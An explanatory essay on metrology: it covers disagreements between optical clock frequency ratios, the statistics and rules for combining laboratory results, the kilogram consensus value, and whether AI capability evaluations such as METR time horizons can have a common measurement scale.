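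The team could rule out some other explanations. Gravity could explain the change only if one laboratory had risen or sunk by nearly a metre relative to the other, and a survey found that their height difference had changed by less than 5 mm. Physicists have also revised the data behind the thermal correction since the first campaign, but applying the new data to the old strontium results slightly increases the disagreement.

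The researchers probably can't trace the disagreement any further, because they rebuilt the strontium clock, the aluminium-ion clock and the network between the campaigns and can't run the old system beside the new one. The 2025 measurement had better checks, which is a reason to prefer it, but it also has some unexplained variation. The ytterbium/strontium ratio varied from day to day by about 3 parts in 10^18 more than the known noise would produce, compared with about 11 parts in 10^18 in the earlier campaign. The aluminium-ion clock is still too noisy to show whether the ytterbium or the strontium clock is responsible.

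### Boulder and Europe

The European campaign of 2023 provides an outside check on Boulder's newer value. Pizzocaro and colleagues compared Turin's ytterbium clock with London's strontium clock and obtained a frequency ratio of 1.207 507 039 343 337 718(32). The newer Boulder value ends in 337 7230(37). The two differ by 4 parts in 10^18, far less than the European uncertainty of 27 parts in 10^18. The European result differs from Boulder's earlier value by four standard uncertainties.

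The table shows how far several values of the ytterbium/strontium ratio lie from the 2025 Boulder result. The differences and uncertainties are in parts in 10^17.

| Ytterbium clock | Strontium clock | Year | Difference from Boulder 2025 | Uncertainty of the value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turin | Paris | 2022 | +21.4 | 2.9 |
| Turin | Braunschweig | 2022 | +5.8 | 2.2 |
| Turin | London | 2023 | −0.4 | 2.7 |
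| Recommended value | Recommended value | 2021 | +10.1 | 1.3 |

The three European measurements used the same ytterbium clock, which had kept a steady frequency ratio to PTB's ytterbium ion clock, so their results differ mostly because of the strontium clocks. A strontium clock that runs low makes the ytterbium-to-strontium ratio too high. If London and Boulder are right, the Paris clock was about 21 parts in 10^17 low in 2022 and the Braunschweig clock about 6. The European teams had suspected errors of about that size from other evidence. The recommended value also looks about seven standard uncertainties too high.

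Measurements at the Japanese institute RIKEN also agree with London and Boulder, so the newer Boulder value is probably closer to the truth. But the European uncertainty is nearly nine times Boulder's, so an error of 1 part in 10^17 in the new Boulder ratio would have gone unnoticed. And nobody has reported a specific fault in the measurements that disagree.

A stated uncertainty is a laboratory's estimate of how wrong its result is likely to be. The groups in these campaigns are among the most careful in physics, yet several of their stated uncertainties turned out to be too small, some by a factor of ten. The Paris group may have suspected a problem from the extra scatter in its own clock, but it needed a comparison with other clocks to learn how large the error was. Boulder's second campaign showed a problem with one of the group's two results, but only measurements elsewhere suggested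 which one. The stated uncertainties of the two ytterbium-ion clocks have held up so far, though only to the level of 7.7 parts in 10^18.

### The criteria for a new second

The metrologists who want to replace the caesium second have included this lesson in their conditions for doing so. Clocks and links must first meet the CCTF's mandatory criteria, which cover, among other things, the clocks' uncertainty budgets, comparisons that test those budgets, continuity with the caesium second and regular contributions to International Atomic Time. Lindvall and colleagues described the testing of uncertainty budgets as the least advanced of all the criteria.

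Progress since then has been uneven. The Boulder ratios meet the threshold of 5 parts in 10^18 for the uncertainty of a comparison. *Development of a Second ¹⁷¹Yb⁺ Ion Optical Clock at NPL* reports uncertainties at that level for comparisons with NPL's own strontium clock and with clocks elsewhere in Europe. But the criteria also require repeated measurements to agree to better than 1 part in 10^17, and Aeppli and colleagues list this as unresolved because their own strontium ratios had changed by ten times that amount. A comparison can meet the uncertainty threshold even if it contradicts an earlier measurement that also had a small uncertainty.

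Optical clocks have had more success contributing to International Atomic Time (TAI). According to Observatoire de Paris' *Optical clocks steering TAI* (2026), a strontium clock in Paris calibrated the time scale for the year from April 2025 to April 2026, with an uncertainty of about 2 parts in 10^16.

Metrologists also have to agree on what the new definition should be. One option is to choose a single atom, as in 1967. The other is to use several at once, for example by fixing the geometric mean of their frequencies, an approach that Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Realization of the SI Second Defined by Geometric Mean*, examine. In the simplest case, with strontium and ytterbium weighted equally, the definition would fix the value of √(ν_Sr × ν_Yb) at some number N. A laboratory with only a strontium clock would then calculate its frequency as:

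ν_Sr = N / √(ν_Yb/ν_Sr)

It would have to take the ytterbium/strontium ratio from published measurements, and an error of 1 part in 10^16 in that ratio would make its second wrong by 5 parts in 10^17. Under this option, disagreements like Boulder's would directly affect the unit of time.

In BIPM's *Resolution 5*, the General Conference on Weights and Measures, the assembly of member states that decides on units, asked in 2022 for proposals on the choice of atom or atoms by its next meeting in 2026. In June 2025, according to the minutes in BIPM's *Session II of the 114th meeting*, Noël Dimarcq, who leads the CCTF, ruled out a major decision in 2026. Experts had not agreed whether to use one atom or several, and those who preferred one had not agreed on which. He also said that users had no urgent need for a new second.

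The General Conference on Weights and Measures met in Versailles in October 2026 and discussed the future redefinition of the second, as 罗 (2026) reported in *国际计量大会决定取消闰秒*. The target date is still 2030. Dimarcq said in a talk that April at *Special Session* (2026) that this date depended on metrologists agreeing on one of the options and the clocks meeting every mandatory criterion.

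## How laboratories' results are combined when they disagree

If metrologists define the second by several atoms, they will need one agreed value for each frequency ratio, including ratios on which good clocks disagree. The same problem arises for mass and many other quantities. Metrologists have developed rules for running comparisons that prevent a laboratory from adjusting its result to match the others, and statistical methods for combining the results. These methods can show that results are inconsistent, but usually not which laboratory is wrong.

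### The rules of a key comparison

National institutes test their main measurement methods against one another in formal exercises called *key comparisons*. An international committee for each field, such as the CCTF for time and frequency, decides what to compare, and one institute, the *pilot*, organises the work. BIPM's *Measurement comparisons in the CIPM MRA* (2021) contains the rules.

The pilot first writes a protocol. It describes the object that will travel between the laboratories, the quantity to measure, the main sources of uncertainty that every laboratory must evaluate, and the method for calculating the reference value. The protocol doesn't have to prescribe how each laboratory makes its measurement, because the purpose is to compare the laboratories' own standards and methods.

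Each laboratory sends its result to the pilot within six weeks of finishing its measurements. The pilot leaves out any result that comes without a complete uncertainty budget. If a result looks anomalous, the pilot asks the laboratory to check its arithmetic, but does not reveal the size or direction of the anomaly. A laboratory that knew its result was 40 units too high could look for corrections until they added up to 40 units, then stop. If the check finds no numerical error, the result stands.

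The participants first see one another's results in a confidential report called *Draft A*. After that, a laboratory may correct only reporting mistakes, such as a typing error or the wrong prefix on a unit. It can't withdraw a result because it is far from the reference value. Participants can change or remove a measured value only if they all agree and there was a clear failure outside the laboratory, such as a fault in the travelling object. A laboratory that considers its result unrepresentative can ask for a new comparison with the pilot or another participant, which counts as a separate exercise.

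The European clock campaigns were research collaborations and had more freedom to exclude results. In a key comparison, Pizzocaro and colleagues would probably have had to keep the results from Braunschweig's strontium clock, because the laser fault was in the laboratory's own equipment.

The final report lists each laboratory's *degree of equivalence*, which consists of its deviation from the reference value and the uncertainty of that deviation:

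d_i = x_i − x_ref, with U(d_i) ≈ 2u(d_i)

Here x_i is the laboratory's result, x_ref the reference value, and u(d_i) the standard uncertainty of the difference. The range within twice this uncertainty of the measured difference should contain the true difference about 95% of the time. Institutes publish the accuracy of their services in an international database. If a comparison contradicts a published claim and the institute hasn't solved the problem within six months, its regional organisation must ask for the entry to be greyed out.

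### Weighted means and tests of consistency

A common choice of reference value is the *weighted mean*, in which laboratories with smaller uncertainties count for more. With u_i as the standard uncertainty of laboratory i, the formulas are:

w_i = 1/u_i²

x̄ = Σw_i x_i / Σw_i

u(x̄) = 1/√(Σw_i)

If the errors are independent and every stated uncertainty is correct, no other weighting gives a smaller uncertainty. But u(x̄) depends only on the stated uncertainties, however far apart the results are. Two laboratories that report 10 ± 1 and 20 ± 1 get a mean of 15 ± 0.7, the same as if both had reported 15 ± 1.

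Statisticians therefore check whether the results scatter more than their uncertainties allow. *Chi-squared* adds up the squared deviations, each divided by the square of the laboratory's uncertainty:

χ² = Σ(x_i − x̄)²/u_i²

For n laboratories with correct uncertainties, χ² should be close to n − 1, the number of *degrees of freedom*. The *Birge ratio* expresses the same comparison as a factor:

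R_B = √(χ²/(n − 1))

A Birge ratio of 2 means the results scatter about twice as widely as they should. A common remedy is to multiply the uncertainty of the mean by the Birge ratio when the ratio exceeds 1. Clock groups also do this within a single comparison, using daily averages instead of each laboratory's result. In the 2022 data of Lindvall and colleagues, the daily Birge ratios were between 1 and 2.1 for most pairs of clocks compared locally or by fibre, but 3.3 to 5.3 for pairs that included the Paris strontium clock.

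The *E_n score* tests one laboratory at a time:

E_n = (x_i − x_ref)/√(U_i² + U_ref²)

U_i and U_ref are the 95% uncertainties, about twice the standard ones. A score above 1 or below −1 means that the laboratory's result differs from the reference value by more than their uncertainties can reasonably explain. This formula assumes that the reference value is independent of the laboratory. If the reference value is a weighted mean that includes the laboratory's own result, the plus sign becomes a minus, because that result has already shifted the mean towards itself. The score is then exactly the same as if the laboratory were compared with the weighted mean of all the others.

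### Three values for one ratio

In 2022 Lindvall and colleagues measured the ratio of the ytterbium ion to strontium with three pairs of clocks that needed no satellite link. All three values begin 1.495 991 618 544 900, and the next three digits were:

- 525(36) for the ion clock and the strontium clock in London;
- 659(8) for the ion clock and the strontium clock in Braunschweig;
- 897(32) for the Braunschweig ion clock and the Paris strontium clock, connected by fibre.

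In units of the last digit, and treating the three as independent, the weights are 1/36², 1/8² and 1/32², or 0.00077, 0.01563 and 0.00098. They add up to 0.01737, which gives:

x̄ = (0.00077 × 525 + 0.01563 × 659 + 0.00098 × 897)/0.01737 ≈ 666

u(x̄) = 1/√0.01737 ≈ 8

χ² = 15.4 + 0.9 + 51.9 ≈ 68

R_B = √(68/2) ≈ 5.8

With two degrees of freedom, the probability of a χ² at least this large is e^(−χ²/2), or about 2 in 10^15. The three results can't all be right within their stated uncertainties. Multiplying the uncertainty of the mean by the Birge ratio increases it from 8 to 44 but leaves the mean at 666.

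A year later Pizzocaro and colleagues measured the ratio with the two London clocks again and obtained 563(23). The weighted mean from 2022 is 103 higher, or 4.3 combined standard uncertainties. The table compares each 2022 result with the weighted mean and the later value.

| Clocks compared in 2022 | Last digits | Share of the weight | E_n against the weighted mean | E_n against the 2023 value |
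|---|---|---|---|---|
| London ion / London strontium | 525(36) | 4% | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| Braunschweig ion / Braunschweig strontium | 659(8) | 90% | −1.5 | +2.0 |
| Braunschweig ion / Paris strontium | 897(32) | 6% | +3.7 | +4.2 |

The Braunschweig result had 90% of the weight because its stated uncertainty was small, so the mean was close to it. The Braunschweig and Paris results were probably both too high, because their strontium clocks had run at too low a frequency. The London result, which turned out to be closest to the 2023 value, had little effect on the mean.

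The 2023 value is an imperfect check on the London result because both come from the same two clocks, so a constant error in either clock would affect both values. But the 2021 reference value for this ratio was 552(69), and it is based largely on earlier measurements in Braunschweig with a different strontium clock. The newer Boulder measurements also support London's strontium clock.

Dropping the dominant result would not have helped, because the weighted mean of the other two is 733, even further from 563. Without the Paris result the mean would be 653, and without the London one 673. An outlier test would have correctly flagged the Paris result first, but the remaining two, from London and Braunschweig, differ by 3.6 standard uncertainties. Physicists had to examine the Braunschweig clock and make more measurements to decide between them.

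### Allowing for errors nobody has found

The weighted mean takes every uncertainty budget at face value. A *random-effects model* assumes instead that each laboratory may also have an error missing from its budget:

x_i = μ + b_i + e_i

Here μ is the true value, e_i is the error that the laboratory allowed for, with standard deviation u_i, and b_i is the unknown extra error. The model assumes that the extra errors come from a distribution centred on zero, with the same standard deviation τ for every laboratory. Possolo (2021), in *CIPM MRA-G-11 v1.2*, uses the term *dark uncertainty* for this hidden spread. The weights become:

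w′_i = 1/(u_i² + τ²)

Nobody knows τ beforehand, so it has to come from the scatter of the results. A widely used estimate, named after the statisticians DerSimonian and Laird, is:

τ² = (χ² − (n − 1)) / (Σw_i − Σw_i²/Σw_i)

If this is negative, τ is set to zero and the model gives the ordinary weighted mean. For the three ytterbium-ion/strontium results it gives:

τ² = (68.2 − 2)/0.00323 ≈ 20,500, so τ ≈ 143

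The hidden spread is about four times the largest uncertainty any group stated. It is so large that the difference between stated uncertainties of 8 and 36 hardly affects the weights, and each result gets close to a third of the total. The model's estimate is 694 with an uncertainty of 84, which matches the plain average of the three results, 694.

| Method | Result | Distance from the 2023 value, in combined standard uncertainties |
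|---|---|---|
| Weighted mean | 666(8) | 4.3 |
| Weighted mean, enlarged by the Birge ratio | 666(44) | 2.1 |
| Random-effects model | 694(84) | 1.5 |

The random-effects estimate is further from 563 than the weighted mean is. It does better in the last column only because its uncertainty is much larger. Under the model, unknown errors fall on both sides of the true value, but the two large errors here probably both made the results too high. Three results are also too few to estimate τ well. If the Braunschweig result had been right, using the model would have replaced a very good measurement with an average that had ten times the uncertainty.

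The best method depends on how the results turn out, but BIPM's 2021 guidelines require the protocol to describe how the reference value will be calculated before the measurements begin. Possolo, a statistician at NIST who led a task group on the subject, proposed that participants agree in advance on how they will choose a method, and choose it only once the results are in. Agreeing on the selection rule in advance makes it harder for laboratories to argue for whichever formula makes them look best.

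The same proposal suggests calculating each laboratory's deviation from a reference value based only on the other laboratories' results. It also recommends using outlier tests only to decide what to investigate, and basing any decision to exclude a result on what the investigation finds. Possolo notes that in some comparisons no reference value is appropriate, and the report should then give only the differences between pairs of laboratories.

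### Results that share a clock

The calculation above treated the three results as independent, but two of them used the same ion clock in Braunschweig. If that clock ran fast, both ratios would be too high. The *correlation coefficient* r measures how far two errors go together, from −1 through 0 for independent errors to +1. For two results that share a clock with systematic uncertainty u_B, Lindvall and colleagues calculated this part of the correlation as:

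r_ij = ±u_B²/(u_i u_j)

The correlation between two ratios that share a clock is positive if that clock is in the numerator of both or the denominator of both, and negative otherwise. Shared random noise adds to the correlation when the two measurements overlap in time. For the two Braunschweig ion results, the correlation coefficient r is only 0.11 because the ion clock contributes little to either uncertainty. Including this correlation changes the weighted mean from 666 to 661 and χ² from 68 to 70.

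In other cases the correlation matters a great deal. Besides the value of 563(23), the 2023 campaign produced a second value for the same ratio, 560(22), from the Braunschweig ion clock and London's strontium clock. If the two values were independent, their average would have an uncertainty of 16. But both depend on the same strontium clock, which contributes most of the uncertainty in each, so they are strongly correlated (r = 0.87). The uncertainty of their average is therefore about 22, and including the second value barely reduces it.

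A negative correlation between two results can make their combination more accurate than it would be if they were independent. In 2022 the fibre network was used to measure the frequency ratios of Braunschweig's ion clock to Turin's ytterbium clock and of Turin's ytterbium clock to Braunschweig's strontium clock, with fractional uncertainties of 2.1 and 2.2 parts in 10^17. Multiplying the two ratios cancels Turin's clock and gives the ratio of Braunschweig's ion clock to its strontium clock. If the two results were independent, the product's uncertainty would be 3.0 parts in 10^17. With the published correlation coefficient of −0.94, it is less than 1 part in 10^17.

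The 38 ratios from 2022 form 38 × 37/2 = 703 pairs, each of which could have a correlation. Lindvall and colleagues found 242 coefficients that weren't zero, 155 of them larger than 0.1 in size. To use these numbers, an analyst arranges them in a *covariance matrix* V. It has the squared uncertainties u_i² along its diagonal and the products r_ij u_i u_j everywhere else. The weighted mean and chi-squared become:

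x̄ = (1ᵀV⁻¹x)/(1ᵀV⁻¹1)

χ² = (x − x̄1)ᵀ V⁻¹ (x − x̄1)

Here x is the list of results and **1** is a list of ones of the same length. If every r is zero, these formulas reduce to the earlier ones. The matrix can include only the shared errors the laboratories know about. If two laboratories take the same wrong number from the same reference table and neither suspects the error, their results will look independent.

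### How the recommended frequencies are calculated

To compile the international list of recommended frequencies, metrologists combine many different frequency ratios with measurements in hertz. They use a *least-squares adjustment*, because a ytterbium/strontium ratio and a strontium frequency are different quantities and can't be averaged together. They treat the frequencies of all the atoms as unknowns, use them to predict the result of every published measurement, and choose the frequencies that minimize χ². The ratios calculated from the adjusted frequencies are then all consistent with one another.

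Suppose laboratories have measured A/B, B/C and A/C independently, with uncertainties of 1, 2 and 2 parts in 10^17. The product of the first two should equal the third but is 9 parts in 10^17 too high. The adjustment divides the 9 parts in proportion to the squared uncertainties, 1 to 4 to 4. It lowers A/B by 1 and B/C by 4, and raises A/C by 4.

If the whole error was in A/B, the adjustment leaves that ratio 8 parts too high and makes the other two, which were right, wrong by 4 parts each. This is the same problem as with the confident laboratory, except that the error now spreads to other quantities. The analyst would at least get a warning, because χ² is 9 with one degree of freedom.

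Something similar may have happened in the 2021 adjustment. When clocks in Braunschweig and Turin first measured the ratio of the ytterbium ion to neutral ytterbium, the result was 11 parts in 10^17 above the 2021 value. Pizzocaro and colleagues point out that the adjustment included no direct measurement of this ratio and derived it from others, including ytterbium/strontium. The ytterbium/strontium value appears to be off by about 10 parts in 10^17, which would lower the derived ratio by the same amount and explain most of the gap.

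Lindvall and colleagues caution that a single measurement with a small uncertainty almost entirely determines several of the 2021 ratios. Metrologists made a new adjustment in 2025.

### The kilogram and its consensus value

Physicists can spend years investigating a disagreement between clocks because the caesium second remains in use in the meantime. They had less time to resolve disagreements about mass. Until May 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of the International Prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder kept near Paris. The new definition fixes the numerical value of the Planck constant, so any institute with a suitable experiment can in principle produce its own kilogram.

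Two methods are accurate enough. One uses a *Kibble balance*, which compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force that physicists can relate to the Planck constant. The other adds up the masses of all the atoms in a nearly perfect silicon sphere.

When the responsible committee reviewed the evidence in 2017, eight measurements of the Planck constant disagreed, some by as much as four standard uncertainties. If each country had based its kilogram on its own experiment, kilograms might have differed between countries by more than the experiments' stated uncertainties allowed. The committee therefore decided that all institutes should use one *consensus value* for the kilogram until the experiments agreed better, and to update that value after each new key comparison.

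*Key comparison of kilogram realizations* (Stock, Conceição and colleagues, 2026) reports the third of these comparisons. To take part, an institute needed an uncertainty below 200 µg, a peer-reviewed description of its experiment with a detailed uncertainty budget, and some evidence that its results were reproducible. Ten institutes used their experiments to determine the mass of one or two 1 kg standards, then sent the standards to BIPM. There the pilot team measured 468 mass differences and combined them by least squares, with a statistical uncertainty of about 0.5 µg. The institutes' uncertainties were between 12 and 54 µg, so the weighing at BIPM added very little to the uncertainty of the comparison.

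The results ranged from 51 µg below the mass unit that BIPM maintains with its platinum-iridium standards to 9.5 µg above it. The weighted mean of nine of them was −10.7 µg, with an uncertainty of 6.4 µg. The tenth institute, from Chinese Taipei, did not count towards the reference value because it does not belong to a member state. If the nine results are treated as independent, their χ² is about 5 with 8 degrees of freedom, which does not indicate inconsistency.

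The 2021 comparison had also passed this test, with a χ² of about 9 for the same number of degrees of freedom. Yet the two institutes with the smallest uncertainties, NRC in Canada and PTB in Germany, differed by 50 µg, or 2.8 standard uncertainties. The other seven institutes had larger uncertainties and their results were mostly close to the mean, so they added little to χ² and made the set look consistent.

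PTB later found that a mistake in its analysis of X-ray measurements had made it underestimate the oxygen on the surface of its silicon spheres. Correcting the mistake raised its new mass values by about 15 µg. Stock and colleagues report that the mistake had similarly affected PTB's results in the 2019 and 2021 comparisons.

The consensus value combines the reference values of all three comparisons. *Report on the Calculation of the CCM Consensus Value for the Kilogram* (Stock and Davidson, 2026) gives these as −18.8, −15.2 and −10.7 µg relative to BIPM's mass unit. Their plain average is −14.9 µg, with a standard uncertainty of 4.7 µg. But the previous consensus value was −7 µg, and the committee can limit any change to 5 µg so that mass standards around the world don't shift abruptly whenever an experiment improves. It did so here and set the new value at −12 µg. The new value's uncertainty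 is 20 µg, which the committee had chosen as typical of a mature experiment.

The average still includes the reference values from 2019 and 2021 as published. If PTB's mistake lowered its results by 15 µg in both years, correcting them would raise the average by about 3 µg, to roughly −12 µg. The limit on changes may therefore have brought the consensus value closer to the truth by chance.

BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented from 1 March* (2025) describes a consensus value as a representation of the kilogram based on results from experiments worldwide. The committee has agreed that mass standards should follow this value, and that 20 µg is a reasonable estimate of how far it may be from the kilogram as defined. If all institutes use it, mass calibrations in Canada and Germany will agree.

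The consensus value of −12 µg is not the best estimate from the data, since even the committee's own average was different. It also doesn't imply that the experiments agree, or that those closest to it are the most accurate. Canada's experiment gave +9.5 µg, but under the committee's policy Canadian calibrations should follow the consensus value. By contrast, BIPM's rules treat a key comparison reference value as a close approximation of the true value.

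## What can serve as a common scale for AI capability

When institutes get different results for a mass, they still agree on what a kilogram is, but nobody has defined a unit of AI capability. Two organisations that test a model therefore have to agree first on what they are comparing.

Clock laboratories have two advantages over AI evaluators in establishing a common scale. Their atoms are identical, and an atom's frequency does not depend on how anyone measures it. AI evaluators can come close to matching the first advantage.

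### The same model in every laboratory

A model's *weights* are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how it responds to input. Some developers publish the weights as files that anyone can download. To check a copy, a laboratory calculates its *hash*, a short string of characters that depends on the whole file. Changing a single digit of one weight produces a completely different hash, so two laboratories that get the same hash can be confident that they have the same weights.

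This has one advantage over a physical standard, which is that copies of a file stay the same. The official copies of the International Prototype of the Kilogram drifted away from it by tens of micrograms over a century.

But a model's weights need software to run them, and that software can contain errors. Before testing an open model, METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, has to find a provider that runs it correctly and stably (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Many leading developers also keep their weights secret and offer the model only over the internet, so an outside laboratory can't check the weights, and the developer can withdraw the model. When METR (2026) revised its main test, it remeasured only 14 of 33 models, partly because some were no longer available.

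Clock laboratories correct their results to the frequency of an undisturbed atom, but AI evaluators have no equivalent reference because a model has no score without an evaluation protocol.

### Ordinal, interval and ratio scales

In 1946 the psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens classified scales by how far one can change the numbers without losing information.

| Scale | Example | What is arbitrary | A statement it supports |
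|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinal | Mohs hardness of minerals | Everything except the order | Diamond is harder than quartz |
| Interval | Temperature in °C | The zero and the size of the unit | 10 to 20 °C is the same rise as 20 to 30 °C |
| Ratio | Mass in kg | The size of the unit | 4 kg is twice as much as 2 kg |

Dividing one clock's frequency by another's gives a meaningful number because frequency has a true zero. The Celsius scale lacks one, so calling 20 °C twice as hot as 10 °C makes no sense. In Fahrenheit, the same temperatures are 68 and 50 degrees.

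*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) applies these distinctions to AI. The percentage of tasks solved is on a ratio scale, since 20% is twice as many tasks as 10%, but it is only an ordinal measure of ability. Someone who gets 6 out of 10 on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who gets 4, but it would be absurd to call them 50% better. A test only has to be roughly related to the ability for the order to hold, but the relation has to be almost exact for the sizes of the differences to mean anything. Determining whether AI progress is speeding up requires comparing those sizes, so it takes at least an interval scale.

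Averages also depend on the scale. The mean of 50% and 90% is 70%. An analyst could equally well average the logarithms of the odds (successes divided by failures) and convert back to a percentage, which gives 75%. The choice of scale hardly matters when two laboratories run the same protocol on the same model, because their percentages should be close together, but it matters more when someone averages very different scores and calls the result a measure of ability.

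### How metrologists compare procedure-defined quantities

For procedure-defined quantities, laboratories standardise the procedure, a reference material, or both. In the Rockwell C test for steel, a machine presses a diamond cone into the metal with a small force, increases the force to about 1,471 newtons, and returns to the small one. If the dent is now h millimetres deeper than at the start, the hardness is:

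HRC = 100 − h/0.002

A dent 0.08 mm deeper gives a hardness of 60 (100 − 0.08/0.002). The 100 and the 0.002 are conventions, and a steel of hardness 60 is not twice as hard as one of 30. Laboratories can still compare results because a written standard specifies the cone, the forces and the timing. They check their machines on steel blocks of known hardness.

Measuring the octane number of petrol, which describes how well it resists igniting too early, also requires reference materials. A technician runs the petrol in a standard one-cylinder engine and looks for a blend of two pure liquids, iso-octane and heptane, that performs the same. If the matching blend is 95% iso-octane, the octane number is 95. Two standard procedures use different engine speeds and temperatures, and ordinary petrol typically scores about ten points lower on one than on the other. Both numbers are correct, but numbers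 from different procedures should not be compared.

For many biological substances, the World Health Organization (WHO) standardises the material but not the method of measuring it. Antibodies, for example, are measured by their effect, and laboratories use different methods. WHO keeps a stock of identical ampoules and assigns each a number of *international units*. In December 2020 it assigned 250 units per ampoule to pooled plasma from people who had recovered from COVID-19. A laboratory tests its own sample and the WHO standard side by side and reports how much stronger or weaker the sample is. If its method reads 30% too high for both, the error cancels, but an error that affects only one of them remains. When the stock runs low, laboratories in several countries test a new batch against the old one so that the unit stays the same.

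### Percentages and reference models

The percentage of tasks solved in a fixed set is the AI measure most like Rockwell hardness, because the evaluation protocol defines it. Two laboratories can compare percentages if both have the tasks and follow the protocol.

Percentage scores become less useful over time. Once the best models solve nearly every task, the test no longer separates them (*saturation*). Published tasks can also end up in the training text of new models (*contamination*), which raises the models' scores without making them better at similar tasks. Test owners can prevent contamination by keeping tasks private, but then other laboratories can't easily repeat the test.

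The percentage also depends on how often each kind of task appears. *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (Romero, Orallo, Martinez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind analysis of MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The analysis found about 740 near-duplicate questions, including a pair that differed only in that one asked about a price ceiling and the other about a price floor. A model that knows the answer to a duplicated question gets credit for it twice. The researchers proposed counting each cluster of similar questions as one, but then the score depends on the software that decides which questions are similar.

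A reference model could do the job of WHO's ampoules. Suppose laboratory A finds that a downloadable reference model solves 40% of the tasks and a new model 60%, while laboratory B, with a different scaffold, finds 30% and 50%. The laboratories disagree about the new model by 10 points. In odds, the comparison looks like this:

Laboratory A: (60/40) / (40/60) = 2.25

Laboratory B: (50/50) / (30/70) ≈ 2.33

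Both find that the new model's odds of success are about 2.3 times those of the reference model. This agreement depends on B's scaffold lowering both models' odds by the same factor, just as WHO's method depends on any error affecting the sample and the standard equally.

Lewis points out that odds form a ratio scale for the chance of beating an opponent or solving a task. A model that solves 50% of a set of tasks has twice the odds of one that solves 33%, but that doesn't make it twice as good at the ability the tasks test.

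A reference model with public weights would never change, but it would become outdated. If it solves none of the tasks hard enough to separate the newest models, its odds of success on them are zero and it can't serve as a reference. Evaluators would have to replace it while it and its replacement can still solve some of the same tasks.

People can also serve as the reference. Keller, Steed and Bergman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, note in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science* that many evaluations have no relevant human baseline. Human baselines are easy to understand but depend heavily on which people take part. According to Lewis, METR found that its own engineers were about ten times faster than outside contractors at tasks drawn from maintaining METR's software. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six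 models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. To check that result, another laboratory would need Epoch's tasks and the standard it applies to employees.

### Time horizons

METR uses human working time as its scale. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, which is how long people take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works.

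The task set that METR released in January 2026 contains 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled people to attempt them under time pressure and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that about four people typically attempt each task, and that METR relies on an expert's value for 29% of the tasks. The model then attempts each task several times, and software scores every attempt as a success or a failure. METR fits a curve to the results:

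p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes people a time t, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50% for any β. METR chooses the h and β that make the observed successes and failures most likely. The 80% horizon follows from the same curve:

h_80 = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If h is 2 hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an 8-hour one. If β is 0.5 instead, its 80% horizon falls to 7.5 minutes.

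A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length can consistently solve some tasks of that length and consistently fail others. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third and always failed another third.

In early 2026, METR estimated the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide because too few tasks were hard enough for the model to fail. In a note that March, METR (2026) gave the horizon as 11 hours 59 minutes on all tasks and 7 hours 11 minutes without the public ones. Contamination could produce such a gap, but Anthropic said it had not trained on the public tasks, and almost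 all of the difference came from a handful of them.

In the same note, METR changed the data so that Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The model had failed a few very easy tasks, which had made the fitted curve shallow. Without those failures, the curve was steeper and crossed 50% earlier. A model near the limit of the task set can therefore perform better and get a lower horizon.

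In May 2026 METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A month later METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's capabilities. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published that November. The update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

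Without such tasks, the estimated horizon depends on guesses. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* analyzes how well an OpenAI model performs without writing out its reasoning. Its result depended on how many unsolved benchmarks it assumed to exist. Assuming three, with tasks of 4, 8 and 16 hours, gave a horizon of 43 minutes, with a 95% interval from 10 minutes to 5.1 hours.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. Of the 228 tasks, 31 take 8 hours or more, and METR had measured times for only five of those. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the *doubling time*, the time it takes the best models' horizon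 to double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If every task length is too high by the same factor, every horizon is too, so the doubling time stays the same.

Changing the tasks can alter the comparison between models. In January 2026 METR expanded its test set from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to different testing software. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 to 214 minutes, while that of an older version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. The ratio of GPT-5's horizon to GPT-4's therefore grew from 16 to 59, although neither model had changed. METR attributed most of the changes to the new tasks and random noise. It considers the new set better but acknowledges that the set measures a slightly different quantity.

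Two laboratories could compare time horizons if they used the same tasks, the same list of human times and the same fitting method. An error in the list would then affect both equally. But only about 15% of the 228 tasks are public, and a laboratory that hired its own people to do the tasks would get different times. Horizons can also differ greatly between kinds of task. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared estimates on METR's scale with the 80% horizons that OpenAI and Google reported for work inside their companies, and found the METR-style figures 33 and 41 times longer.

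A shared task set would not make a reference model reliable either. When METR ran its older tasks on both its old and new testing software, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 1.3 times that of OpenAI's o3 on one and 2.1 times on the other.

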